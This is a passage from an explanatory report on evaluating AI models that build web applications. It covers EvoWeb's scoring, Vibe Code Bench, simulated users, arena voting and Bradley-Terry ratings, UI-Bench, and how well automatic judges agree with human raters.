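EvoWeb's main score, the Grade, represents users with different amounts of patience. A user with a tolerance of 0.6 gives up after the first round that scores below 0.6, and every later round counts as zero. The Grade is the average score over all tolerances from 0 to 1. A simpler way to get the same result is to multiply each round's score by the lowest score in any earlier round and average the products.

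Suppose two models each build the teacher's quiz in ten rounds. The first miscounts correct answers in round 1 and fails half of that round's tests, but gets everything right in the other nine rounds. The second gets everything right until round 10, when it fails half of the tests.

The first model's Grade is 0.50. Round 1 contributes 0.5, and each later round contributes 1 × 0.5 because the lowest earlier score is 0.5. The second model's Grade is 0.95, because nine rounds contribute 1 and the last contributes 0.5.

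| Scoring rule | Mistake in round 1 | Mistake in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all rounds | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| EvoWeb's Grade | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Nothing counts after the first imperfect round | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Web-Bench's rule, if the retry also fails | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Both models made one mistake of the same size. The first model scored low only because its mistake came early; it completed nine later tasks perfectly. Web-Bench's rule would have left those tasks untested. A mistake by the evaluator has the same effect, so a wrong verdict in round 1 changes the score far more than one in round 10.

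The Grade is still reasonable for judging whether users will stay, because people who give up on a bad first version never see the good later ones. The plain average is better for judging how well a model handles the later tasks. The choice of score can change the ranking considerably. Qwen3.8 came ninth by Grade but second when no round after the first imperfect one counted. A benchmark could also start every round from a correct version of the earlier work, but then the model would not be extending its own code.

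### Databases, logins and payments

EvoWeb's features all run in the browser, and Asuka-Bench uses made-up data instead of a server. In Vibe Code Bench, Tran and colleagues ask for complete applications and give the model up to five hours, a database, a login service, an email server and a payment service in test mode. A browser agent then carries out tests such as creating an account, writing a post and signing out. The suite has 100 specifications, and the published scores come from 50 of them.

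In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of the tests. It passed 71.3% for applications that needed neither email nor payments, but only 29.6% for those that needed both. Across all 16 models, missing features caused 47% of the failures in applications that started. Problems with signing up, logging in or getting the right role caused 20%, and another 15% came from rules that blocked users from doing something they should have been able to do, often because database permissions were wrong. Tests of a self-contained page are unlikely to reveal the last two kinds of failure.

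Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), the current leaderboard, lists 53 models. These are some of its results from 3 December.

| Model | Score | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% | $22.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | $19.73 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2% | $6.76 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% | $3.23 |
| Muse Ember | 64.0% | $0.05 |

The scoring has become stricter since March. A test used to pass if 90% of its steps succeeded, so a typical test with about eleven steps could still pass with one failed step. Since 23 November, every step has had to succeed. A second judge model now reviews each failure and rejects those that the evidence doesn't support. This should raise scores, but when Vals AI regraded the same applications under the new rules, all the scores fell. The rise from 61.8% to 83.5% therefore probably understates how much the models have improved. Muse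 Ember, which costs five cents per application, now scores higher than the March leader did.

The benchmark doesn't measure design, security or code quality. Tran and colleagues also required all models to use React and one database service, so the scores may not apply to other tools.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Human reviewers found that FronTalk's simulated user stayed faithful to the original intent in 98% of cases with text but only 76% with drawings. When Wu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulated user for drawings, faithfulness rose to 95%. The pass rate of one tested model, Qwen3-VL-30B, also rose from 39.1% to 53.1%, although that model hadn't changed. Scores are therefore comparable only if the same model simulated the user.

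A simulated user can pass on every wish correctly and still behave unlike a person. Asuka-Bench's user has the results of a systematic test and can describe each failure, while the teacher might try three questions and write "the star thing is broken". InteractWeb-Bench gives each user one strong fault and divides the tasks equally among four types of fault. Real people can be vague and contradictory in the same sentence, and only 27% of the real requests in WebCraftBench were vague. FronTalk's user continues for ten rounds however bad the page is.

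These users' wishes are also fixed from the start. Real people often change their minds when they see the result, which is one of the main reasons development takes several rounds.

For EvoWeb, Nukrai and colleagues asked three judge models which set of follow-up requests a mature website would be more likely to need. The judges preferred the set adapted from real products to an invented set 69% to 74% of the time. This is decent evidence that the requested features are plausible, but a model wrote both sets, and the comparison included no requests from real users. A stronger test would compare simulated conversations with recorded ones, such as the sessions that developers donated for SWE-Together.

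Precise feedback probably makes Asuka-Bench easier than working with a real client, while extreme vagueness probably makes InteractWeb-Bench harder. Both are still useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but neither score predicts how satisfied a model's users would be.

### The price of having few projects

Long projects take a lot of time and money, so each of the six suites has only 32 to 101 projects, even when it has thousands of checks. Xu and colleagues estimate that a senior engineer needs four to eight hours to complete one Web-Bench project, and running Claude Fable 5.2 on Vibe Code Bench's 50 test applications costs about $1,100.

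These benchmarks have so few projects that each one has a large effect on a model's score. In Asuka-Bench, one more completed project raises a model's completion rate by 2 points, and the confidence intervals for GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 overlap. In March, the standard errors for the leading models on Vibe Code Bench were between 4 and 5 points, about as large as the current gap between first and fourth place.

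Scores for particular kinds of application are much less reliable still, because each kind may have only a few test applications. In Vibe Code Bench, two test applications need payments but not email, and seven need both. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 12.5% on the two and 29.6% on the seven, although adding email should not make payments easier. EvoWeb has only one browser game, so it can't show which model is best at extending games.

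EvoWeb and InteractWeb-Bench both start from WebGen-Bench's 101 specifications, so good results on all three benchmarks are not independent evidence. A model trained on WebGen-Bench's published instructions could have an advantage on each of them.

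## Asking people which result they prefer

Benchmarks simulate users because testing with real people is slow and expensive. A public arena avoids most of the expense by letting anyone build applications for free and asking them to vote on the results. The person who wanted the application also judges it, so nobody else has to write a checklist or guess what a vague request meant.

LMArena, a company now called Arena, launched WebDev Arena in December 2024. One vote had four steps:

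1. A user typed a request, such as "Build a simple chess game".
2. The site passed it to two models without naming them, and each wrote an application.
3. The user tried out both applications side by side.
4. The user voted for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad".

Suppose a teacher asks for a multiplication quiz and is shown two side by side. The left one is bright and cheerful, while the right one is plain but lets each child choose which times table to practise. The teacher has to weigh the colours against the choice of tables, and the vote doesn't record how much each one mattered. Voters also see applications with errors, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, so a model also loses votes when its code doesn't run.

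### The first 103,096 votes

Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, in *WebDev Arena*, compared these votes with those on Chatbot Arena, the company's older site for written answers.

| Vote | WebDev Arena | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 36.6% | 34% |
| Right | 37% | 34% |
| Tie | 7.8% | 16% |
| Both bad | 18% | 16% |

People chose a winner in almost three quarters of the WebDev Arena votes, probably because two applications are easier to tell apart than two pieces of text. The high share of "both bad" votes came partly from code that didn't compile or relied on nonexistent software libraries. The left and right applications won almost equally often, so voters had no general preference for either side.

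The requests fell into 11 broad categories, the largest of which were website design (15.3%), games (12.1%) and clones of existing products (11.6%). Half of the requests were no longer than 11 tokens, or about eight English words.

Many of these requests were sample prompts from the site's main screen. People sent the most popular one, for a clone of a code editor, 4,189 times. When Vichare and colleagues removed the repeats, only 61,473 votes remained. The ranking still hardly changed. An early version of Grok 3 fell from fourth place to seventh, but the models in those four places were within nine points of each other. Arena still offers ready-made requests on its front page, including ones for a landing page and a browser game.

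The site also instructed models to write a single file using React, the TypeScript language and a styling tool called Tailwind. Willison remarked in *WebDev Arena* that the site was really a benchmark for those three tools. Most models also had to return their code in a fixed data format. Four models tested both ways scored between 13 and 89 points higher without the format. Vichare and colleagues call all four differences statistically significant, but the smallest is within the combined margin of error. The largest, for a version of Gemini 2.0, is big enough to show that the format lowered some models' scores much more than others'.

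### From votes to ratings

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a single number. If R(A) and R(B) are the ratings of models A and B, the expected chance that a voter prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

The 400 in the formula comes from the Elo ratings used in chess. CodeSOTA's *AI Code Arena*, a separate site that tracks these ratings, lists a gap of 181 points as a win rate of about 75%, while the formula gives 74%.

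In September 2026, Arena reported 1,765 points for the leading model on its web development board, 77 more than for the second. The exponent is therefore −77/400, or −0.1925, and 10 to that power is 0.642. The leader is expected to win 1/1.642, or about 61%, of its comparisons with the second model. The table shows the expected win rates for some other gaps.

| Models compared | Gap in points | Expected wins per 100 votes |
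|---|---|---|
| Top two on Code Arena, February 2026 | 7 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 61 | 59 |
| Top two, September 2026 | 77 | 61 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, WebDev Arena | 117 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, WebDev Arena | 551 | 96 |

These figures don't include the number of ties. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, a rate of 61% could mean 48 wins, 26 losses and 26 ties in 100 comparisons.

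Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a gap of about 70 points, so A should be about 141 points above C. These ratings predict that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. This is useful on a leaderboard with 90 models, which can form 4,005 pairs.

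The prediction can be wrong if the models are good at different things. If C is unusually good at games and most of the comparisons between A and C are about games, C might win more of them than A, a result that a single number per model can't represent.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any predictions, so a rating of 1,765 on one leaderboard can't be compared with 1,500 on another.

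The ratings also have margins of error. In February, Arena (2026) gave the top two models 1,567 ± 17 and 1,560 ± 15 points, and listed first and second place as possible for both.

### What Code Arena changed

By late 2025, models could do more than write a single file in one go. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* announced Code Arena, in which a model works as an agent that plans the application, uses tools to create and edit files, and can revise its work when the user asks for changes. Users can look at both the files and the running application before they vote.

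LMArena asks voters to consider whether the application does what it should, whether it is easy to use, and whether it matches the request. Design and taste also count. Each vote is a single choice, so the overall rating can't show which of these factors determined it.

LMArena started the new ratings from zero because the old votes were for applications built under different rules. This was the right decision, because a model with many old wins would otherwise have kept its lead without showing that it could work with files and tools.

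The board has changed several times since then, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) and Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Code Arena takes over the web development board |
| February 2026 | Separate rankings for single HTML documents and for React applications with several files |
| April 2026 | A board for applications built from an image |
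| May 2026 | Seven categories of request |
| July 2026 | Full-stack applications, with databases, logins and live deployment |

Each split makes the ratings more informative but less precise. Shortly before the February split, the leader on the combined board had 1,625 votes and a margin of error of 17 points. On the first HTML board, the leader had 419 votes and a margin of error of 33 points, and it was 3 points ahead of the second model (Arena, 2026).

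Arena sorted more than 250,000 requests from five months into the seven categories, and a request could belong to several. About 29% asked for something based on a known product or design, such as a Windows 95 desktop with windows that users can drag. Simulations made up 15.3%. Business websites, dashboards and consumer applications were becoming more common, while games and simulations were losing share.

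The best model depends on the category. GPT-5.5 did especially well in games and simulations, and Meta's Muse Spark did well on business websites and consumer applications. WebDev Arena had earlier found a larger difference, with Gemini 2.0 Flash among the worst models for games but much better in other categories. For someone who needs a model for dashboards, the leaderboard for data applications is more useful than the overall one, provided its margins of error are small enough to tell the models apart.

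### Where the boards stand in late 2026

On 19 June, Arena (2026) had 391,241 votes on 90 models, up from 151,146 votes on 41 models in February. Claude Fable 5 led with 1,654 points.

Arena's rankings change quickly. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of them by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-0902 fourth for web development in the first week of September. Ten weeks later, the site reported that the highest Chinese model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, in twelfth place, so the Alibaba model had dropped at least nine places. Its code was presumably no worse than before, but Arena had added more than a dozen models, including new ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

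Arena now also ranks models without asking people to compare anything. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, uses 1,064,228 sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. It combines four signals:

- whether the agent completed the task
- whether the user praised it or complained
- how well it followed corrections
- how reliably it used the command line

Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 1,487 points, 107 more than Claude Opus 5.5. These points don't come from votes between pairs, so the formula above can't turn them into a win rate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is slightly ahead of Fable on task completion alone, and a typical task costs $8.38 with Sonnet and $33.11 with Fable. The index covers coding work in general, so a high rank is only indirect evidence that a model builds good web pages.

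### Design Arena: a similar vote with a different winner

On Design Arena, the public also compares results without knowing which model made them, but the site concentrates on design. Rozier (2026), in *Web design*, counted 23 boards on the site in November 2026. They cover games, mobile applications, 3D scenes and office documents as well as websites.

On 20 June, Design Arena announced that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had overtaken Claude Fable 5 to take first place for single HTML pages. One day earlier, Fable had been 61 points ahead of GLM on Code Arena.

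Both results can be right, because the two arenas test models under different conditions. In Design Arena's *How GLM-5.2 Beat Fable 5 at Website Design*, each model gets one request and one attempt, and it can't work as an agent. Code Arena lets models use tools and revise what they have written. GLM-5.2 can't process images, which is a handicap when a model could otherwise look at its page and correct it, but not when it has only one attempt. The voters may also differ. Design Arena's result is more relevant to a developer who wants a quick mock-up, and Code Arena's is more relevant to one who wants an agent to build an application over several steps.

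### UI-Bench: expert voters and fixed requests

In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) also had people choose between two results, but controlled nearly everything else. They compared ten products that turn text into applications, such as Lovable, Bolt and Replit. Each product combines a model with instructions, templates and images, and two products may use the same model.

GPT-5 wrote 30 client briefs of about 150 to 180 words for sites such as online shops, portfolios and local business pages. A third of them asked for applications that save data. Every product worked from every brief, which gave 300 results. The team allowed each product two attempts at a brief, and up to two repairs per attempt if the page didn't display, so the scores are a poor measure of how often a product fails.

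The voters were 194 invited professionals, mostly designers, developers and researchers. They had to view each page in full before they answered one question: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" They couldn't choose a tie. The wording of the question encourages voters to apply professional standards instead of their personal taste.

Jung and colleagues collected 4,075 votes and calculated ratings with TrueSkill, a system related to Bradley-Terry that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Every product starts with a rating of 25.

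| Product | Rating | 95% interval | Votes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchids | 30.12 | 26.61 to 33.55 | 67.5% |
| Figma Make | 27.46 | 24.11 to 30.81 | 57.1% |
| Lovable | 27.14 | 23.77 to 30.51 | 54.8% |
| Replit | 20.95 | 17.56 to 24.34 | 38.9% |

The paper describes Orchids as substantially ahead of Figma Make. Their intervals overlap a good deal, but the win rates support the claim. They differ by more than 10 points, and each has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, based on about 815 comparisons per product. However, all the votes are about the same 30 briefs, so Orchids could do less well on a different set.

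Figma Make accepts only 500 characters, so it worked from shorter briefs, but it still came second. The voters may not have cared about the missing details, or they may have liked the freer designs that a short brief allows.

Fixed briefs give every product the same tasks and let other teams repeat the test. But no real client wrote the briefs, and companies can prepare for them now that the full set is public. The results date from August 2025, and a public arena would have updated its results many times since. Jung and colleagues limit their claims to visual design and didn't measure loading speed, accessibility or code quality.

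### What a vote can and can't detect

A vote is the best available evidence of whether somebody got what they wanted from a vague request. The teacher would immediately notice sensible decisions about things the request left out, which WebCoderBench's checklists hardly reward. A vote also reflects the result's overall appeal. Since new requests arrive every day, a model can't memorise the answers as easily as it can for a fixed set of tasks.

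People are less likely to notice faults that don't show right away. Suppose the cheerful quiz covers the multiplication tables from 1 to 12, picks questions at random without repeats, and has the wrong answer stored for one of its 144 questions. A teacher who tries ten questions has a 7% chance of meeting the faulty one. The teacher would also have to recognize the error, which is easy for 7 × 8 but not on a page about orbital mechanics. Some people would probably have voted for Zhang and colleagues' falling apple, even though it fell at a constant speed instead of accelerating.

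Security is even harder to judge by looking. A full-stack shopping site might show each customer's order at a URL that ends in the order number. If the server doesn't check who is making the request, anyone can change the number and read another customer's order. A voter who buys one pair of shoes and sees the right confirmation has no reason to try this. As arenas add applications with databases and logins, more of the important faults will be of this kind.

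Problems that appear only in rare uses hardly affect the ratings. A page that doesn't work with a screen reader is useless to some blind people, but a sighted voter won't notice. Even if one voter in a hundred noticed the problem, the other 99 votes would decide the rating.

The main drawback for developers is that the votes don't come with reasons. If a model loses 61% of its votes against a rival, its developers can't tell whether to work on layout, speed or correctness. VISTA's separate scores for placing a control and making it work are much more useful for deciding what to fix.

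### Do good looks win?

Critics often say that public votes reward style over function, and Design Arena's own analysis offers some support for this. IT之家's *超越Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in this analysis, GLM-5.2's win rate was 6.0 percentage points higher in sessions where it used libraries for features such as charts and 3D graphics. Carefully designed interactions added only 1.2 points.

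This correlation has other possible explanations. GLM may be especially good at the kinds of pages where people want charts. A chart can also be what the user needs, and then it is part of the page's function as much as its style.

The many "both bad" votes on WebDev Arena show that voters notice when neither result works. For written answers, Arena can adjust the ratings for features such as length and formatting, because a long answer full of bullet points isn't necessarily better. An equivalent adjustment for web pages would discount much of what users asked for, because style is part of the task.

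The objection is therefore only partly right. Voters penalize faults that appear within the first minute or so, but miss those that take longer to find. A model could therefore earn a high rating by producing a good first screen, even if the rest of the page or application works poorly. Comparing its rating with its results on a functional benchmark would reveal this, and anyone choosing a model for serious use should look at both.

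A popular style may not be good professional style either. Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*, attributes GLM's success to reliable, template-like design. In UI-Bench, by contrast, Jung and colleagues found that the lowest-ranked products tended to produce generic templates, with the same card grids and blue buttons across sites. An expert who has looked at dozens of pages can notice this repetition, which somebody who sees only one page would miss.

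### Who votes?

Arena's voters are people who visit a website to compare AI models, not a representative sample of the public, and many probably know more about software than the teacher does. More votes reduce the effect of chance but not this bias. If voters on the site like dark backgrounds more than other people do, even half a million votes will overstate how much the public likes them.

Arena has dealt with some related problems. In September 2025, it began to remove votes from users whose voting patterns were statistically odd, such as those who seemed to click at random. In May 2026, it started to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and found that these voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both effects on four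 leaderboards, none of which is for web development. These measures improve the quality of the votes but do not change who votes.

Experts are also an unrepresentative group of voters. UI-Bench's voters were mainly English-speaking professionals, and 89% of them had never used an AI tool to make a website or application. Jung and colleagues themselves note that expert taste matches that of ordinary users only moderately well.

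A company with unusual users can hold its own vote by taking requests from its customers, having two models build each one, and letting the customers choose without knowing which model built which. With 100 votes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the vote can detect a strong preference but can barely detect one like the 61% in September.

### Testing many versions in private

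*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an academic study of Chatbot Arena, made the most serious accusation, that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The study also estimates that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open models together received less than a third. Companies with more data can learn more about what voters like.

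Private testing can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical versions are each rated with a margin of error of 17 points, like the leader's in February. On average, the highest rating will be about 17 points too high, which implies an expected win rate of 52% against an equally good model. The effect is small, but it is more than twice the gap between the top two models on that board.

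Arena replied that any company may submit as many models as it likes, so one that submits more isn't getting special treatment. That answers the complaint about access but not the one about luck. Arena responded more convincingly in September 2025, when it began labeling models that were tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the public version. The new votes are as likely to underrate a model by chance as to overrate it, so the advantage disappears if the final rating depends only on them.

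Fresh votes can't remove a real difference between the versions. If one of the 27 uses more animation and voters like animation, it will keep winning after the release. Whether that is unfair depends on what the rating is for. The rating accurately measures what Arena's voters like, but it may overstate how well the model builds applications, because the company has adjusted the model to these particular voters. A company that tests 27 versions can adjust its model more closely than a small laboratory that tests one.

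The study covered written answers, and no comparable figures exist for Code Arena. Private tests could be even more valuable there, because each web development leaderboard has fewer votes and chance therefore affects its results more.

### Who pays for the ranking?

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service had annualized revenue of $100 million. The service's customers include companies whose models Arena ranks, so Arena has a reason to keep them happy.

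In Arena's defence, members of the public cast the votes without knowing which model they are choosing. The company would also lose its value to customers if people stopped trusting the rankings. No published evidence shows that it has changed a rating to please anybody.

Blind voting keeps a model's name from influencing the vote, but Arena still decides which models to pair, how often to show each one, which votes to discard and when to add a model to the leaderboard. In July 2026, for example, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards, including Code Arena, from votes cast since the start of that month. The changelog doesn't give the reason.

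Outsiders could check such decisions if Arena regularly released Code Arena's votes, including those it discarded and its reasons for discarding them. They could then recalculate the ratings and see whether the filters favour paying customers. The release would also give model developers more data to tune on, but the largest ones already have plenty. For WebDev Arena, Vichare and colleagues published a notebook that lets readers explore the data and the analysis.

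## Checking an automatic score against people

*ArtifactsBench* reports 94.4% consistency with human votes, while Yang and colleagues report that their evaluator, Cookie, agrees with people 61.6% of the time. The first figure measures agreement on the ranking of whole models. Cookie's measures agreement on individual pairs of web pages, which is much harder to achieve, so the gap doesn't mean that the first evaluator is better.

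### Verdicts, pairs and rankings

The table sorts the published figures by whether they concern single artifacts, pairs or rankings of whole models.

| What they agree on | Evaluator | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single artifacts | MiniAppEval | Experts, on 600 artifacts from three models | 90.7% to 94.5% |
| Pairs | ArtifactsBench | Experts, on 280 queries and six models | 90.95% |
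| Pairs | WebCraftBench | Reviewed votes on 197 pairs | 85.3% |
| Pairs, with ties | Cookie | Annotators, on 132 queries and four models | 61.6% |
| Model rankings | ArtifactsBench | WebDev Arena | 94.4% |
| Model rankings | WebCraftBench | Code Arena, for 17 models | Rank correlation of 0.890 |

These percentages have different chance baselines. Tossing a coin gets half of the pairs right if there are no ties, and fewer if there are. For single artifacts, the score from guessing depends on what proportion of them are good.

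The 94.4% ranking score for ArtifactsBench comes from adding up how many places each model is out of position. This total is usually divided by the largest possible total, and the result is subtracted from 1. Both 94.4% and Web-Bench's 69.4% on the same measure would fit a comparison of twelve models, for example, where the largest possible total is 72. The models would be out of position by a total of 4 places for ArtifactsBench and 22 for Web-Bench. A random order of twelve models would score about 34% on average (own calculation).

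A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With 17 models, a correlation of 0.890 means that a model's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about two places.

Ranking models correctly is easier than judging each pair of pages correctly, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose people prefer model A's page to model B's for 60% of queries, and an evaluator matches their choice on only 70% of the pairs. If its mistakes are random, it picks A's page for 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%, of the queries. Over 500 queries, it would rank A above B about 96% of the time.

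In ArtifactsBench, with three screenshots per artifact, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts on 91% of pairs and Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 71%, yet the two judges ranked the tested models very similarly. Either judge would do for choosing a model, but Qwen would be a poor choice for deciding which of two pages to show a user.

Adding more queries doesn't cancel out mistakes that always favour the same model. For example, ArtifactsBench ranks o3-mini slightly higher than human voters do because its checklists give points for qualities of the code that voters can't see.

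### When failing everything is right 81.5% of the time

Zhang and colleagues checked MiniAppEval, the evaluator for MiniAppBench, by having four experts label 200 artifacts from each of three models. The experts passed only 18.5% of GLM-4.7's artifacts, so a judge that failed every one without opening it would agree with the experts on 81.5%.

One judge that Zhang and colleagues tried, GPT-5.2 with a strict threshold of 0.9, failed all of GLM's artifacts, and the paper lists its accuracy as 81.5%. At the usual threshold of 0.8, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about 76.5% of these artifacts and GLM-4.7 about 72.5%, so both were less accurate than a judge that fails everything.

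Kappa corrects for this problem:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

MiniAppEval and the experts each passed 18.5% of GLM's artifacts. Two raters who each passed 18.5% at random would both pass 3.4% of the artifacts and both fail 66.4%, so they would agree on 69.8%. MiniAppEval and the experts agreed on 94.5%, which gives a kappa of (0.945 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698), or 0.82. A judge that failed every artifact would agree with the experts on 81.5%, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so its kappa would be 0.

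| Model that wrote the artifacts | Failing everything | MiniAppEval | Kappa (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 81.5% | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.5% | 90.7% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 92.3% | 0.84 |

MiniAppEval's accuracy is highest for GLM, but its kappa is highest for GPT-5.2, whose artifacts are harder to judge by guessing.

This version, for two raters, is called Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups by averaging the agreement over all pairs of raters. The four experts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, which means any two of them agreed on roughly 95% of the artifacts. MiniAppEval therefore agrees well with the experts, but less than they agree with each other.

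The automatic scores match each other across repeated runs even more closely than they match people's scores. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated the same artifacts five times, the kappa between runs was at least 0.95. Most of the mistakes must therefore recur from run to run, so repeating the evaluation would do little to correct them.

Accuracy on new artifacts may also be slightly lower than reported, because Zhang and colleagues chose the judge and the threshold using the same 200 tasks they used to measure agreement.

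### An F1 score that adds nothing

Zhang and colleagues also report F1, a common measure when most cases belong to one class. For passes, F1 is twice the number of artifacts that both the judge and the experts passed, divided by the judge's passes plus the experts' passes, so a judge that fails every artifact scores 0.

The judge and the experts each passed 37 of GLM's 200 artifacts, and the accuracy of 94.5% means that they disagreed on about 11. The F1 for passes should therefore be about 85%, but the paper gives 94.5%, the same as the accuracy. The F1 scores for the other two models are also within 0.1 points of their accuracy. The published figures are probably averages of the F1 for passes and the F1 for failures, weighted by the number of artifacts in each class. When a judge passes about as many artifacts as the experts do, this average is almost the same as accuracy, so it has the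 same base-rate problem.

Other results in the paper use the F1 for passes only, and mixing the two affects one of its conclusions. Zhang and colleagues compared four settings for the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, and concluded that 1.0 was the best or nearly the best. But they used the weighted F1 for that setting and the passes-only F1 for the other three. With the same formula for all four, 1.0 would have the lowest average (own calculation). The choice of Gemini 3 Pro as the judge is better supported, because its average accuracy was also clearly the highest of the five candidates.

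### Close pairs and ties

For WebCraftBench, Liu and colleagues sampled 200 votes from Tencent's internal arena, of which 197 had two valid applications. Six annotators reviewed every vote and corrected those they considered careless, then two more people checked a fifth of the results. The automatic evaluator agreed with 168 of the 197 votes (85.3%) after these corrections.

Agreement depended heavily on the gap between the two applications' scores. This gap is in standardised units, meaning that each part of the score is measured relative to its usual spread.

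| Gap between the scores | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.25 | 65 | 73.8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 86.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 86.7% |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98.0% |

The overall figure therefore depends on what share of the pairs are close. Here, about a third were. If two thirds had been close, the same evaluator would have agreed with people on about 80% of all pairs. A developer comparing two strong models should expect many close pairs, so the 73.8% may be more relevant.

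Cookie had a harder test. People ranked the results of four models for each query, and Yang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs. If people considered two pages equally good, Cookie also had to rate them as a tie. Yang and colleagues argue that 61.6% agreement is reasonable because people often disagree with each other about open-ended web pages.

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) supports these findings. Two experts independently compared 100 pairs of pages from WebDev Arena and agreed on 91.3% of the pairs when ties were left out, but on only 65.0% when ties were included. Cookie's 61.6% is slightly below the second figure, though the pages and the people were different.

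### WebDevJudge: a test for the judges

Li and colleagues needed reliable human verdicts to measure how well language models judge web pages. The original arena votes were not reliable enough, as the team's experts agreed with only 53.0% of them, or 77.4% when ties were excluded.

The initial set had 10,501 pairs of pages from the arena. Removing unclear requests, pages that didn't run and blank screens left 1,713. Of these, 700 were sampled, and 654 remained after further checks. For each request, a language model wrote yes-or-no tests, grouped into those for the user's intention, the page's elements and its behavior. Two experts with a background in software engineering used these tests to compare the pages. They preferred the first page in 269 pairs and the second in 276, and judged the other 109 to be ties.

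Agreement between annotators was 89.7% on a sample of the final labels. In an earlier trial on 50 pairs with hand-written lists, it was 92.0% with ties included and 95.5% without them. The lists seem to have helped mainly in identifying pages that were equally good, since the experts had already agreed on most other pairs. They also made the labels depend less on personal preference, because everyone was checking the same things.

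| Evaluator | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| People comparing the two pages | 84.6% |
| GPT-4.1 comparing the two pages | 70.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet comparing the two pages | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1 scoring each page separately | 60.9% |
| Agent that tested each page in a browser | 60.6% |
| Always choosing the second page (own calculation) | 42.2% |

A judge that never gave a tie could score at most 83.3%, even if it got every other pair right.

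Judges did better when they were shown both pages at once, by more than 8 points on average. Scoring a page from 1 to 5 requires a stable idea of what a 3 looks like, while a comparison only requires deciding which page is better. But the order of the pages can affect the result. Without scoring criteria, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 16.7% of cases when Li and colleagues swapped the pages, nearly always in favour of whichever came second. These cases weren't mostly ties, so random choices between equally good pages don't fully explain the changes. Telling the model to ignore the order didn't solve the problem.

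The judges also took requirements too literally. One requirement was a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration", but the page had a row for rating a "Presentation". People accepted this, but the judge model and the agent both rejected it, even though they were instructed to count equivalent features.

The agent's poor result is more surprising, since it could click on parts of the page. It carried out a list of tests in the browser and summed up the results, and a mistake at any stage could make its verdict wrong. Some tests were too general to separate the two pages, and others were so specific that a page failed for a minor difference. The agent also misread what happened on the screen.

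To find out more, Li and colleagues made a separate set of 502 small tests, each of which asks whether a page can do a particular thing. UI-TARS-1.5, the model that operated the browser, and GPT-4.1, which only read the code, were both right 75.1% of the time, but they made opposite mistakes:

- Of the features that GPT-4.1 said worked, 27.9% did not. It saw code for them but couldn't check that the code did its job.
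- Of the features that really worked, the agent missed 29.7%, often because it couldn't operate the page.

Combining the two evaluators helped only a little. Li and colleagues counted an interactive feature as working if either evaluator said it did, and agreement rose from 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-4.1. This rule counts working features that only one evaluator missed, but it also counts every broken feature that GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted.

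All these judges date from 2025, and current models are probably better judges. WebCraftBench's 85.3% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge doesn't prove this, because it used different pairs and its results don't include ties.

### What happens when a part is missing

Several teams removed parts of their evaluators to see which parts mattered. Zhang and colleagues did this for MiniAppEval on a set of artifacts, about a third of which were good.

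| Version of MiniAppEval | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Complete | 89.6% |
| Without the source code | 70.7% |
| Without the agent | 66.5% |
| Without the reference | 60.1% |
| Failing everything (own calculation) | About 66% |

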